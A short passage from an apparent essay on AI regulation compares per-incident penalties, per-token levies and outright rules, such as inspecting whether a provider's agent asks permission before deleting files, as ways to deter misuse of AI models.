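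A penalty can deter deliberate misuse if it is likely enough. The targeted fraud in the break-even example earned an average profit of $75 per attempt. A 0.75% chance of having to pay $10,000 would wipe out that profit, as would a levy of $15 per million tokens. The penalty would not affect honest users, but it would do little to deter a criminal whom the police can't identify or reach. No company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, either.

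When the danger is known in advance, an outright rule may be easier to enforce than any of these charges. Weitzman gives the example of an open-pit mine, where measuring how much pollution seeps into the ground is difficult but checking for the required equipment is fairly easy. Similarly, an inspector could test whether a provider's agent asks permission before deleting files much more easily than a tax office could estimate the expected harm from each run.
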